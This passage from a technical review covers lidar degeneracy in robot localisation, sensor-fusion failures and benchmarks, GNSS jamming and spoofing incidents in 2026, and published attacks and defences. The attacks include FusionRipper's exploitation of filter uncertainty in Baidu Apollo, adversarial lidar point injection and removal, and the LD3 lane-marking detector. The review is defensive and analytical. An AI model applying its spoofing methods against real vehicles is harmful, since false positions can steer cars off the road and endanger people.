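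In practice the eigenvalue is never exactly zero. The algorithm estimates each normal from noisy points, so some side-wall normals tilt slightly along the corridor and appear to provide information about that direction. Hatleskog and Alexis show that each point adds, on average, the variance of the error in its normal to H. If the normals in the example are off by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), the 1,000 side-wall points add 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 to the eigenvalue along the corridor. With no end wall in view, the software would compute an uncertainty of 1.9 centimetres for a position it cannot determine. A denser lidar makes this worse, because more points add more false information.

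*DAMM-LOAM* (2025) describes two common tests for degeneracy. One compares each eigenvalue with a threshold. The other uses the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. This ratio is 250 in the corridor with four end-wall points. It doesn't change when the lidar returns twice as many points, but it is a single figure for all six directions.

Rotation and translation also have different units. A point 20 metres away can add as much as 400 to a rotational eigenvalue but at most 1 to a translational one, so *Degeneracy-Resilient Teach and Repeat for Geometrically Challenging Environments Using FMCW Lidar* (2026) rescales the two parts of H before comparing eigenvalues. Testing each part separately is simpler, but Hatleskog and Alexis point out that both parts can appear non-degenerate while the full matrix is degenerate. This can happen in a round tank,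 where a vehicle away from the centre can turn and move sideways at the same time without changing its view of the wall.

Their field tests show that a fixed threshold transfers poorly between sites. For the standard eigenvalue test, they set the threshold to 24 on a construction site and 48 in a mine, but good results in the mine required 150. In a bicycle tunnel they used 123, and the estimated length of a 500-metre section was still about 110 metres too short. In a tank, the best threshold was zero, which switches the protection off.

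Their own method uses the noise figures in the lidar's datasheet to estimate how much of each eigenvalue is false. It computes the probability p that the real information is at least ten times the false information, then multiplies the pose adjustment in that direction by p. In the corridor example, p would reach 0.5 with about 25 end-wall points, so the method would discard the real information from only four. This caution helped in the mine, the only one of the four tests with a reference trajectory. The average position error there was 0.04 metres, compared with 0.57 metres using the threshold of 48. In the other three tests, Hatleskog and Alexis judged drift by looking for repeated structures in the maps.

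All these calculations keep each point paired with the same surface, but a shifted scan pairs its points with new neighbours, which may fit just as well. *LiLi* (Hulchuk, Bayer and Faigl, 2026) tests for this by finding the best pose, displacing it slightly and running the matching again. If the scan settles in a different place, the pose is undetermined in that direction. The test takes three extra rounds of matching, one for each axis. On synthetic data, the method halved the alignment error compared with an eigenvalue test. It also completed a 430-metre round trip through a tunnel on which the eigenvalue test failed.

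### Restricting updates to well-determined directions

Once the software has identified a weak direction, it can take the position in that direction from odometry and use the scan for the rest. Suppose wheel odometry gives a movement of 1.00 metre along the corridor and 0.02 metres across it, while the scan match gives 0.60 and 0.05. The restricted update keeps the 1.00 metre from the wheels and takes the 0.05 metres from the scan.

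Tuna, Nubert and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in *Informed, Constrained, Aligned* (2024), using the same degeneracy detector for each method that needed one. A hard constraint forbids any adjustment in the weak direction while the software solves for the pose. Truncation sets the inverse of the weak eigenvalue to zero before solving. Remapping solves for the full adjustment and then removes the part in the weak direction. The table gives average position errors from a tunnel and from a walking robot's trip between a forest and an open field.

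| Method | Tunnel | Forest and field |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scan matching | 2.90 m | 2.62 m |
| Robust loss function | 1.76 m | 0.88 m |
| Odometry in place of scan matching | 1.54 m | 0.66 m |
| Remapping | 1.13 m | 0.37 m |
| Truncation | 1.11 m | 0.54 m |
| Hard constraint | 1.10 m | 0.49 m |

Robust loss functions reduce the influence of points that fit badly. They do not solve the problem in a corridor, because the points there fit well but do not contain the missing information. Remapping had the lowest error of these methods in the forest test even though its map was visibly misaligned, probably because the score covered only position, not rotation. Hard constraints and truncation produced usable maps in all four experiments.

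Every restricted update depends on the odometry that replaces the scan. When Tuna and colleagues added heavy noise to the motion estimate in a simulation, almost every method diverged, but the hard constraint did not. Skipping scan matching worked for an excavator that had good odometry and passed briefly between two buildings. It failed in the forest test, where soft ground disturbed the robot's leg odometry. Skipping also discards the accurate sideways measurement that a corridor provides.

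A false alarm makes a method reject measurements it should use. In the bicycle tunnel, one of the methods that Hatleskog and Alexis tested classified both the lengthwise and sideways directions as degenerate throughout the flight, so it discarded good measurements of the side walls and the estimate drifted sideways.

### Wheel, inertial, timing and calibration errors

A slipping wheel turns further than the vehicle moves. The error is smooth and usually has the same sign, so the estimator can absorb it gradually without any large innovation. Comparing the wheel readings with those of the inertial unit or a camera can expose the slip, provided that sensor is accurate.

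An inertial unit saturates when the motion exceeds its measuring range. A gyroscope limited to 250 degrees per second records only 25 degrees of a 30-degree turn made in 0.1 seconds. The missing 5 degrees put the position estimate 1.7 metres off to the side after another 20 metres of travel. Bias is a smaller but persistent error, and the filter estimates it by comparing inertial predictions with measurements from other sensors. A bad scan match can therefore corrupt the bias estimate, which then causes drift after the lidar has recovered.

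Working sensors can also conflict if their clocks or assumed mounting angles are wrong. When a robot turns at 90 degrees per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds between lidar and gyroscope causes a 9-degree difference in heading, which displaces a wall 20 metres away by about 3 metres. *Ultra-Fusion* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the delay by computing the rotation rate separately from each sensor and finding the time shift that best aligns the two curves. This requires enough rotation, so it does not work when a vehicle is driving straight.

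In a simulated outdoor scene with a delay of 300 milliseconds in either direction, their system's error was 0.7 to 1.0 metres without this correction and about 0.04 metres with it. When they rotated the assumed lidar mounting by 10 degrees on a real recording, the error was 0.75 metres without correction and 0.25 metres with it. FAST-LIVO2, a widely used lidar and camera system, was off by 940 metres in the same test, though it had lost little accuracy with mounting errors of up to 4 degrees.

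Complete dropout is easier to detect than any of these faults. The estimator can continue without the sensor if the others still determine motion in every direction. Otherwise, it has to dead-reckon from inertial data.

### Weighting and switching sensors

A fusion system normally weights each sensor by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the wheels give the position along the corridor with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, while the lidar has the falsely low standard deviation of 1.9 centimetres from the earlier example. The lidar then gets 87 percent of the weight, and if its position is wrong by 1 metre, the combined estimate is wrong by 0.87 metres. Weighting works well when the variances are right, but a wrong measurement can outweigh a correct one if its variance is set too low.

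Switching avoids this by removing a suspect sensor entirely. *Towards Robust Sensor-Fusion Ground SLAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ground-Fusion++, which normally estimates its pose from lidar and inertial data. If the lidar returns too few features or consecutive scans align poorly, it switches to a second system that uses a camera, inertial unit, wheel sensors and GNSS. The researchers tested this by adding artificial noise to the data in two intervals of each of two corridor recordings. Switching reduced the error from 6.14 to 1.67 metres on one recording and from 26.66 to 1.73 metres on the other.

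The rule detects poor scan alignment, which this kind of noise causes. A scan from a smooth corridor can pass both checks, because it may have many points and align almost perfectly at the wrong position. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the system handles noisy lidar than that it detects degeneracy.

Ultra-Fusion makes these decisions inside a single factor graph. For each sensor, the software computes a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means lower reliability:

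- The lidar score uses the smallest eigenvalue of H, the condition number, the spread of surface normals and the number of matched points.
- The camera score uses the number of tracked points, their spread across the image and the reprojection error.
- The inertial score uses saturation, the amount of motion and the fit with neighbouring poses.
- The wheel score uses the difference between wheel and inertial motion.
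- The GNSS score uses the quality of the fix, its stated uncertainty and its innovation.

A sensor's factors stay in the graph if its score is below a threshold and it has enough valid measurements. Otherwise the system removes them or reduces their weight. Tian and colleagues tested this by turning the scoring off for one sensor at a time. Scoring reduced the average error by 75 percent for lidar, 36 percent for cameras and 41 percent for wheels. Checking GNSS fixes reduced the error from 2.77 to 1.79 metres on a route that passed through an area without reception.

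Removing all the lidar factors in a corridor also removes the 0.1-centimetre measurement across it, which a restricted update would keep. The scores can also point to the wrong sensor. If the inertial unit saturates on a bump, the wheels appear to slip, and the system may discard the wheel data just when that data is needed. The scores test whether sensors agree, so they cannot reveal an error that two sensors share.

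### Training a network with missing inputs

A learned fusion network estimates pose or motion from several sensors. If every training example includes data from all of them, the network may come to rely on the most accurate sensor and fail when that sensor drops out. To prevent this, developers can blank out random inputs during training so that the network has to produce good estimates from the rest.

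This prepares the network for missing data but not for wrong data. A blank lidar input looks nothing like a sharp scan of a featureless corridor, so a network trained only on blanks does not learn to discount the scan. The network also sees few examples of rare combinations of missing sensors. If each of five sensors has a 10 percent chance of being blanked, only 0.7 percent of examples lack exactly the lidar and the camera. Developers can add realistic faults and common combinations to the training data, but only those they think of. Hatleskog and Alexis similarly object that networks that detect degeneracy need labelled training data, which limits how well they generalise.

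### Staged failures on one robot

To compare systems on the same failures, Zhang and colleagues built M3DGR, a dataset recorded by a small wheeled robot with two lidars, two cameras, inertial units, wheel sensors and GNSS receivers. It has 32 recordings that cover 11.9 kilometres and about four hours. The team staged four kinds of failure:

- For visibility loss, they switched off or toggled the lights, had a person walk in front of the robot, or covered the camera.
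- For degenerate geometry, they drove the robot along a long corridor and from a corridor into a lift.
- For wheel slip, they lifted the driving wheels off the ground, turned sharply, and drove over grass and rough roads.
- For GNSS denial, they drove from an area with reception through one without it and back.

On a 189-metre route over grass, position estimates from the wheels alone had an error of 25 metres. Ground-Fusion, an earlier system that checks for wheel slip, had an error of 1.33 metres.

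Motion capture or precise satellite positioning provided the true path for most recordings. In the corridor, lift and GNSS-denial runs, however, the team could only compare the robot's first and last poses, using a visual marker. This is a serious limitation for testing degeneracy, because a system that shortened every movement by 20 percent would still finish a closed loop at its starting point and appear to have no error.

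### The comparison of more than 60 systems

Tian and colleagues added five simulated recordings and tested more than 60 SLAM systems on ten of the real ones. They marked a run as failed if the system did not start, lost track, crashed or produced unusable timestamps. The table shows the number of completed runs for existing systems, excluding Ultra-Fusion and three simple wheel and GNSS baselines.

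| Recording | Cameras without lidar (11 systems) | Lidar without cameras (39 systems) | Lidar and cameras (8 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 6 | 35 | 7 |
| Covered camera | 1 | 39 | 8 |
| Long corridor | 8 | 23 | 6 |
| Corridor and lift | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| GNSS denial | 5 | 36 | 6 |

Of the 13 lidar systems that completed the lift recording, only Adaptive-LIO had an error below 1 metre, and one was off by 87 metres. The GNSS figures are weak evidence of how losing satellites affects accuracy, because most of these systems never use satellite signals and the recording tests them only on a long outdoor drive.

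The lift was the hardest test, and the main reason may be the cabin's motion rather than degeneracy. Inside a closed cabin, the lidar detects surfaces on every side, so H can show no sign of degeneracy. But the cabin moves with the robot, so the lidar and camera both measure no movement while the accelerometer registers the ascent. A test based on eigenvalues would then favour the sensors that are wrong about the vertical position. This would also explain why adding a camera helped so little.

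Tian and colleagues also ran Ultra-Fusion on the same ten recordings with different sets of sensors, which shows how losing a sensor affects its performance. The averages below cover completed runs only.

| Sensors, in addition to the inertial unit | Average error | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, camera and wheels | 0.15 m | 10 of 10 |
| Lidar | 0.19 m | 10 of 10 |
| Camera and wheels | 2.23 m | 10 of 10 |
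| Camera | 3.34 m | 9 of 10 |
| Wheels | 13.3 m | 9 of 10 |

The camera-only version failed when the team covered the lens, and adding wheel data was enough to prevent the failure. Lidar contributed most of the accuracy. Adaptive-LIO, which has no camera or wheel input, had an average error of 0.23 metres, so the full set of sensors reduced the error by less than 10 centimetres compared with the best existing lidar system. Each version ran with a fixed set of sensors from the start, so the results don't show how the estimate behaves at the moment a sensor fails.

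Small differences in these rankings deserve little weight. Ground-Fusion++'s error in the corridor recording was 1.00 metre in the 2025 paper but 5.69 metres in the 2026 one, while its error in the lift recording fell from 5.28 to 2.48 metres. The two papers share several authors, who tested their own systems on their own dataset and adjusted some of Ultra-Fusion's settings for individual recordings. The fixed-threshold results from the mine and the tank suggest such settings may not work as well in a new place.

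The KAIST dataset, recorded by a car in South Korea, tests the system on data collected by another group. On four of five routes, wheel and inertial data alone came within about 4 metres of the full system, while lidar, camera and inertial data without wheel data were off by more than 400 metres. On the fifth, a 3.4-kilometre drive at an average of 97 kilometres per hour, the error was 280 metres with wheel and inertial data and 335 metres with lidar, camera and inertial data. Combining all of them reduced the error to 12 metres, still several times the width of a lane.

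## Jamming and spoofing of satellite positioning

GNSS satellites orbit at about 20,000 kilometres, and their signals reach the ground with roughly a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. A receiver can find such a faint signal because it has a copy of the code that each satellite repeats. It shifts this copy until it lines up with the incoming signal, and the size of the shift gives the signal's travel time. Even a weak transmitter on the ground can produce a much stronger signal at the receiver than the satellites do. If this interference hides the code, the receiver reports no position or an erratic one.

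The civilian codes are public so that any manufacturer can build a receiver, but this also lets outsiders generate signals in the right format. A receiver that follows false signals measures false travel times and therefore calculates false distances to the satellites. It normally checks its position by testing whether the distances are consistent with each other, but a consistent set of false distances passes this test as well as the real ones do. The receiver can therefore report the wrong position with a small uncertainty.

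Spoofing is worse than jamming for a vehicle that combines several sensors. A jammed receiver drops out, and the vehicle can keep locating itself by matching lidar scans or camera images to a map, whereas a spoofed receiver keeps supplying false positions that pull the estimate away from the truth. Like a bad scan match, these positions can also corrupt the filter's estimate of inertial bias, and that error causes drift after the false signal has stopped.

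### What authentication and antennas can stop

Authentication lets a receiver check that a navigation message came from a satellite. Galileo's open service attaches a short code, computed with a secret key, to its messages and releases the key later. The receiver stores the message, waits for the key and recomputes the code to see if it matches. A forger who does not yet have the key cannot produce a matching code. The receiver also needs the approximate time from another source, or it could accept a message forged with a key that is already public.

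Authentication protects the content of the navigation message but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. A recorded and retransmitted signal therefore carries a valid authentication code but gives a false distance. Military signals also use an encrypted ranging code that outsiders cannot generate, but a delayed copy can still deceive the receiver. Authentication does not help against jamming, because a receiver that cannot detect the satellites' signals has no message to check.

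An antenna array combines the outputs of several antennas so that signals from a chosen direction cancel out. This can suppress interference from a few directions, but the receiver also loses any satellites in those parts of the sky. The array can also measure the direction of each signal. Genuine signals arrive from all over the sky, whereas those from a single false transmitter share one direction, so comparing directions can expose even a delayed copy of an authentic signal. Reflections and multiple transmitters make this check less reliable, and an array is larger and more expensive than an ordinary antenna.

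### How common interference has become

According to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026), a regional report by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, contained 25,756 reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing from January 2023 to September 2024. Jamming reports had risen 58 percent and spoofing reports 375 percent. The combined rate was 0.77 reports per 1,000 flights, and the Middle East and Europe were the worst affected. ICAO warned that interference can disable navigation, terrain-warning systems and the equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position.

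These reports probably miss many cases. A separate workgroup estimated that spoofing affected about 41,000 flights between 15 July and 15 August 2024, almost four times the number of spoofing reports in ICAO's 21 months of data. Percentages are even harder to compare. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) estimated that spoofing of civil aviation rose by 500 percent between January and August 2024. ICAO's regional report gives the same percentage increase in the spoofing rate, but over the whole 21 months, so neither figure confirms the other.

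On 9 November 2026, aircraft over the Netherlands lost GPS for about 20 minutes. *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack* (Gore-Langton, 2026) cites a report by the newspaper NRC that the interference affected dozens of aircraft. Dutch air traffic control confirmed that seven had trouble with their satellite-based approach guidance while landing at Schiphol, and that all landed safely with help from controllers. Its spokesperson called jamming a plausible cause, according to Dagblad010's *Gps-signaal van tientallen vliegtuigen bij Schiphol verstoord* (2026).

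Air traffic control did not say who caused the interference. John Wiseman, a data analyst, traced it to the North Sea north of the island of Texel, near sea level, where six Russian-flagged ships were sailing. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS, attributes the interference to Russian naval vessels in *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) and describes it as the first in memory to reach so far west. NRC counts it as the second large case over the Netherlands in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with RNTF's description. The location supports the suspicion that the signal came from a ship but doesn't prove which one.

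Two weeks later, from 21 to 23 November, strong interference affected Stockholm, Gotland, the Åland Islands, Helsinki and Tallinn. Jamming over the Baltic has been almost normal since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but this weekend was unusual, as Andersen (2026) notes in *I Sverige registrerede man store mængder GPS-jamming i weekenden*. The Swedish Transport Agency saw no sign of a natural cause such as a solar storm and declined to blame a state without specific evidence, according to InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026). A Danish naval officer, Johannes Riber, said that suspicion fell mainly on Russia. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports an analyst's view that the source was a ship with its tracker switched off. The two views are compatible, but neither is established. Katola also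 reports that the interference forced a Finnair flight to climb away from its approach to Kuopio in Finland and land from another direction.

Interference can also come from a country's own tests. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach in California reported GPS outages. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, found jumps in the positions broadcast by at least seven vessels. One container ship briefly appeared to travel at more than 100 knots, and another vessel stopped broadcasting its position for nearly an hour. Aircraft and fixed reference stations recorded anomalies in the same hour, across an area more than 100 miles wide. The local harbour safety committee recorded a GPS testing event as the likely cause in its minutes. Haley and Goward think the most likely cause was a scheduled test at the Point Mugu Sea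 Range, though the data cannot confirm this.

They consider the jumps consistent with spoofing, but other disruption can also make a receiver report erratic positions, so some incidents are hard to place in either of ICAO's categories. A simple speed check would catch false positions that imply a container ship is travelling at 100 knots. A false position that moves smoothly away from the true one is harder to detect, even with other sensors on board.

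### Why other sensors may not correct a false position

The share of a false position that a Kalman filter adopts depends on how often each sensor reports and how large an uncertainty it reports. The inverse of a variance measures information, and the filter adds up the information from successive measurements. A sensor that reports f times a second with a standard deviation of σ therefore supplies f/σ² each second. Suppose GNSS positions have a constant false offset, lidar positions are correct, and the filter accepts both. If each correction is small and the motion prediction adds no further error, the estimate settles at this share of the offset:

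GNSS share = (f_G / σ_G²) / (f_G / σ_G² + f_L / σ_L²)

G stands for GNSS and L for lidar. The table gives the formula's results for a false offset of 0.3 metres, with one GNSS position per second.

| Lidar positions per second | Reported lidar σ | Reported GNSS σ | GNSS share | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 17% | 0.05 m |
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 50% | 0.15 m |
| 5 | 0.10 m | 0.05 m | 44% | 0.13 m |
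| 5 | 0.30 m | 0.10 m | 64% | 0.19 m |

The same false GNSS position causes nearly four times as much error in the filter's estimate when the reported lidar uncertainty triples. The filter is working as designed, since it should rely more on GNSS when the lidar is less reliable. But it weights the two sources only by their reported uncertainties, and a spoofed position can be reported with a small uncertainty.

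The gate can then make the error permanent. Suppose false GNSS positions have pulled the filter's estimate 0.5 metres off, and its estimated standard deviation is 0.1 metres. The lidar then recovers, and its positions again have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The innovations, which are the differences between measured and predicted positions, should have a standard deviation of 0.14 metres, so a three-standard-deviation gate rejects any position more than 0.42 metres from the prediction. The correct lidar positions are 0.5 metres away, so the filter discards them. GNSS is now the only source of position, and the error can grow uncorrected.

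In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) reported what they named the take-over effect in the fusion software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system used in robotaxis. The software combined GPS, inertial data and lidar positions matched to a map, and its developers had measured an average error of 0.054 metres. Shen and colleagues replaced the GPS positions in recorded sensor data with false ones and did not broadcast a signal.

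On a four-minute recording from Sunnyvale, California, they searched for the false positions that would move the estimate furthest sideways within ten seconds. In 76 percent of the ten-second windows, even the most damaging false positions moved it less than 0.895 metres, the distance they calculated would take a car off a local road. The first false position could move the estimate by at most 0.06 metres, and the lidar then corrected it five times before the next GPS position arrived. But in 14 percent of the windows, the error grew exponentially and exceeded 2 metres. On synthetic data without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 0.076 metres.

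The noise mattered because it made the system less certain. Shen and colleagues compared four possible causes of the growth. The filter's uncertainty when the growth began had the strongest association with it (odds ratio 21), followed by the uncertainty reported by the lidar (odds ratio 12). The gap between the lidar position and the estimate had a weaker association. Inertial measurements had no statistically significant association, though later work has challenged this result.

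The FusionRipper attack exploits these uncertain periods. Tests used six recordings, one from Apollo and five from the KAIST driving dataset. When the attack could last two minutes, it moved the position estimate far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97 percent of attempts on every recording, and far enough to put it in the oncoming lane in at least 91.3 percent. These rates can be high even though only 14 percent of short windows are vulnerable, because the attack has many chances. If twelve successive windows were independent, the chance that at least one was vulnerable would be 84 percent.

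Those success rates use the attack settings that worked best on each recording, which nobody would know beforehand. Settings chosen in advance succeeded in 84.2 and 80.7 percent of attempts. The KAIST recordings also lacked the map that Apollo's lidar needs, so Shen and colleagues supplied perfectly accurate lidar positions and gave them a typical reported uncertainty, which should have made the attack harder.

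Fusion did protect Apollo against random false positions, which produced an off-road error in only 3.7 percent of attempts, compared with 96 and 97 percent for two less accurate fusion systems tested on the same recording. Good tuning therefore helps much more against false positions that ignore the state of the filter than against those that exploit it.

Before publication, the researchers contacted 29 companies working on self-driving vehicles. Synced (2021), an AI news site, reported that 17 had started investigating and one was working on a fix.

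### How the vehicle's motion changes the result

*The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the earlier analysis underestimated the effect of motion. A filter uses measured acceleration to predict velocity, so an error in orientation makes it assign some of that acceleration to the wrong direction. At 2 metres per second squared, a heading error of one degree adds a false sideways acceleration of 0.035 metres per second squared. This effect disappears at constant speed on a straight road.

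The first tests used synthetic data to separate the effects of motion from those of sensor noise. As acceleration increased, the filter applied a higher gain to GPS positions. The condition number of its system matrix rose to nearly 900 at 15 metres per second, so small measurement errors could have much larger effects on some parts of the estimate. With a constant false offset, the sideways error exceeded its expected value by up to 16 percent during acceleration and by up to 31 percent when speed and turning rate increased together. Changing only the turning rate, at a steady 2 metres per second, made a difference of less than 2 percent.

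They then gave Apollo's software sensor data from a real vehicle driving at five speeds between 0.5 and 4.5 metres per second, again with false GPS positions added. The error rose with speed, as their model predicted, but every average lay between about 4.6 and 5.2 metres, a change of no more than about 13 percent for a ninefold increase in speed. This effect is small compared with the difference between vulnerable and resistant periods in the FusionRipper experiment.

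On one recorded Apollo dataset, an attack that took account of motion produced an off-road error in 82 percent of attempts, compared with 59.5 percent for FusionRipper. For errors into the oncoming lane, the rates were 73.5 and 45.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues added large random errors to the false positions in both attacks, which probably helps explain why FusionRipper did worse than in its original study. The dataset contained only three periods of acceleration and three of steady driving, so the exact margin may not carry over to other roads. The team's success rates of up to 100 percent on other datasets are even weaker evidence, because they come from repeated attempts at the most vulnerable point the team had found.

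Finally, the researchers ran Apollo on a small research vehicle on a closed road, at 1 to 4 metres per second. Software inserted the false positions, and the vehicle steered into the kerb. This shows that the error can reach the steering of a real vehicle without other parts of the system stopping it. The test provides little evidence about fast driving, because the vehicle could not exceed 4.5 metres per second. It also did not measure how hard it is to make a receiver accept a false signal, since the researchers broadcast none.

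Researchers still disagree about how much motion matters. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Chang and colleagues that sensor update rates strongly affect the success of spoofing, as the formula above would suggest, but that steady motion was the more vulnerable state. Both findings could hold for different filters and sensor settings. Developers would be unwise to test resistance to spoofing at only one constant speed, or to assume that the result applies to a filter with different update rates.

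### Checking the position against the lane

A vehicle can also compare its fused position with something that GNSS does not influence. LD3, a defence that two of the FusionRipper researchers helped develop, uses lane markings (Shen, Luo and colleagues, *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, 2023). A later section covers more general statistical and learned detectors, such as the one in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025).

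Suppose a false position moves the fused estimate 0.8 metres to the right. The controller steers left until the estimate is back in the centre of the lane, which leaves the car 0.8 metres left of centre. According to the fused position and the map, the offset is now zero, but a camera looking at the lane lines measures 0.8 metres. LD3 takes the difference rᵢ between the two offsets at each moment and keeps a running total:

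Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + |rᵢ| − b)

The allowance b stops small, normal differences from accumulating. With an allowance of 0.3 metres, successive differences of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 metres give running totals of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.1. A threshold of 0.9 would trigger an alarm at the third measurement.

After an alarm, the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At 26.3 metres per second, the average speed on one of the test highways, stopping takes 6.6 seconds and 86 metres, and the car has to keep steering during that time. LD3 combines the camera's offset with the fused offset, giving less weight to whichever has recently placed the car further from the lane centre. This weighting also limits the harm if someone has deceived the lane detector instead.

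Shen and colleagues tested LD3 on 562 FusionRipper attacks added to four recorded KAIST drives. LD3 detected every attack before the car would have touched a lane line, and it raised no false alarms. The average sideways error at detection was below 0.5 metres. The car would have touched a line while braking in four cases, but it ended up inside its lane in all 562. However, when the car braked after detecting an attack but kept using the fused position, more than 75 percent of the attacks on one highway recording still pushed it far enough to leave the road.

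The perfect score should be read with some caution. The 562 attacks are far from independent tests because they start at different moments on the same four drives, and the researchers measured detection and false alarms on those drives for a range of thresholds. They also calculated what the lane detector would have reported from a displaced car, instead of running it on images taken from the displaced position. Four drives without a false alarm are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low enough for a fleet that drives all day.

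LD3 also worked in four simulated driving scenarios and on a real research vehicle. The vehicle was 2.7 metres long and drove at 2 and 4 metres per second along a straight lane, 3.5 metres wide, marked out in a car park. The researchers inserted the errors directly into the localisation output, so this tested the detection and steering but not the fusion filter. With LD3, the vehicle stopped within 0.1 metres of the lane centre. Without it, the vehicle kept drifting until the researchers stopped it by hand.

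The LD3 defence depends on lane markings that the camera can detect. In the FusionRipper data, only 15 of 1,813 attacks reached their goal on roads without lane lines, which suggests that LD3 could cover more than 99 percent of the attacks. But this figure applies to the roads in those recordings, and snow, worn paint, glare and unmarked streets would reduce it. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that a simultaneous attack on the lane detector and the fused position could in theory defeat LD3.

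Small errors can also stay below the allowance. In the example above, a steady error of 0.29 metres would never raise an alarm, although it would use up almost exactly a car's margin in a 2.7-metre lane. Shen and colleagues found that LD3 kept even an idealised attack designed to avoid detection from reaching its goal, but that goal was an error of 1.3 metres on local roads and 1.9 metres on highways. On a straight road, lane lines also don't show how far along it a car is. A car whose estimate was 20 metres too far forward would still appear centred in its lane, and could brake or turn in the wrong place.

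## Deliberate interference with laser scans and camera images

A vehicle that loses satellite positioning, or detects a false satellite position, has to rely on its lidar and cameras. Attackers can interfere with these sensors too. In published tests, false or missing laser points shifted lidar position estimates by several metres, and altered images made camera-based trackers drift or lose their position.

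### Why a coherent false structure does more harm than noise

Scan matching searches for the pose that minimises the sum of squared residuals, so every wrong point shifts the solution slightly. Random errors shift it in different directions and mostly cancel out, but the shifts add up when the wrong points together resemble a wall in the wrong place.

Suppose 150 points with equal weight fix a car's position along the road, and 100 of them are wrong by 0.3 metres. If all the errors point the same way, the estimate moves by

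100 × 0.3 / 150 = 0.20 metres

If each error is equally likely to point forwards or backwards, the typical movement is only a tenth of that:

√100 × 0.3 / 150 = 0.02 metres

Scan matchers usually discard pairs of points that are too far apart, so a false wall far from any real surface may have no effect. An error of 0.3 metres can be small enough to pass this check.

Missing points do not bias the pose estimate, because the remaining points are still consistent with the correct pose. But if the missing points were the only ones that fixed the pose in some direction, the scan no longer determines the pose in that direction, just as a scan of a smooth corridor does not determine position along its length.

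### The worst error that can pass the outlier check

Laconte, Lisus and Barfoot (2023), in *Toward Certifying Maps for Safe Registration-based Localization Under Adverse Conditions*, derived a formula for the largest pose error that such faults can cause. Leaving out ordinary noise, it is

worst error = d × Σ |aₖ|

Here d is the distance beyond which the matcher discards a pair, and aₖ is how far the estimate moves per metre of error in point k. The sum covers only the faulty points. In the example above, each aₖ is 1/150 and d is 0.3 metres, which again gives 0.20 metres.

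Laconte and colleagues used the formula to rate maps by calculating, for each place, how much of the scan could be faulty before the chance of an error above 0.2 metres exceeded 1 percent. On an urban route, this limit averaged about 15 percent but fell to 6.7 percent at the weakest point. The route was especially vulnerable at a large junction with few structures nearby. In a set of underground tunnels, the lowest limit was 3.3 percent.

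Such faults also occur by accident. In a winter recording from a forest in Quebec, a truck parked beside a garage wall slightly shifted the surface the lidar measured. The wall was the only structured object in view, and the analysis had rated that spot vulnerable.

On 250 simulated scans, the formula usually overestimated the error of a real scan matcher, and when it underestimated the error, it did so by centimetres. It is therefore useful as an approximate upper bound, but the bound is not guaranteed. The formula also assumes a good first guess of the pose, so it does not cover a series of bad matches in which each starts from the previous result.

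In *Prepared for the Worst*, Zhang, Laconte and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to maximise the matching error by moving each point of a scan by up to about 1 metre. On about 32 kilometres of driving, the average error rose from 0.07 to 1.86 metres. Moving the whole scan by a similar distance caused an error of only 1.16 metres, so the error depended on the pattern of the shifts as well as their size. Errors were below 2.2 metres in most places but reached 3 to 5 metres in a few, such as junctions beside car parks.

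A trained network doesn't necessarily find the worst error. In some structured places, such as highways beside buildings, the formula found larger errors than the network did. The network could also move every point in the scan, which few real faults would do. Zhang and colleagues matched each scan separately, so the test doesn't show how much of the error a full system with odometry would have corrected.

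### Attacks on lidar-only localisation

In SLAMSpoof, Nagata and colleagues interfered with the lidar on a moving ground vehicle and measured the effect on three lidar-only localisation methods. The table shows the errors in the estimated path.

| Method | Points removed | False points added |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

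The paper's summary gives errors above 4.2 metres for all three methods, but this is true only when points were removed. Even the smallest error in the table is several times the 0.74-metre margin on a highway lane. The true errors may have been larger, because each error is the distance to the nearest point on the undisturbed path. An estimate 5 metres too far along the correct path would have counted as almost no error.

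In simulation, false points did more harm than missing ones. In real scans, missing points did more harm. Nagata and colleagues attribute this difference to their equipment, which could add only part of the intended false structure to the real scans.

The threat model makes the attack easier than it would be against many vehicles. The attacker knows the vehicle's fixed route and can identify its type of lidar. Localisation uses neither an inertial unit nor GNSS. The researchers also limited the lidar's range to 50 metres to create more variation in vulnerability along the route, which removed distant landmarks that could have helped localisation.

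The size of the error depended heavily on location. The researchers identified the direction in which the laser points constrained the vehicle's pose least, then scored each place by how far the points that fixed the pose in that direction were concentrated on one side of the vehicle. In simulation, the average error was below 0.7 metres in the least vulnerable group of places and between 1.3 and 16.7 metres in the most vulnerable group. They suggest adding other sensors at sites that score above a threshold. However, false points still caused an average error of 7.7 metres for KISS-ICP in the group just below that threshold, so a site below it is not necessarily safe.

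### Attacks on lidar with an inertial unit

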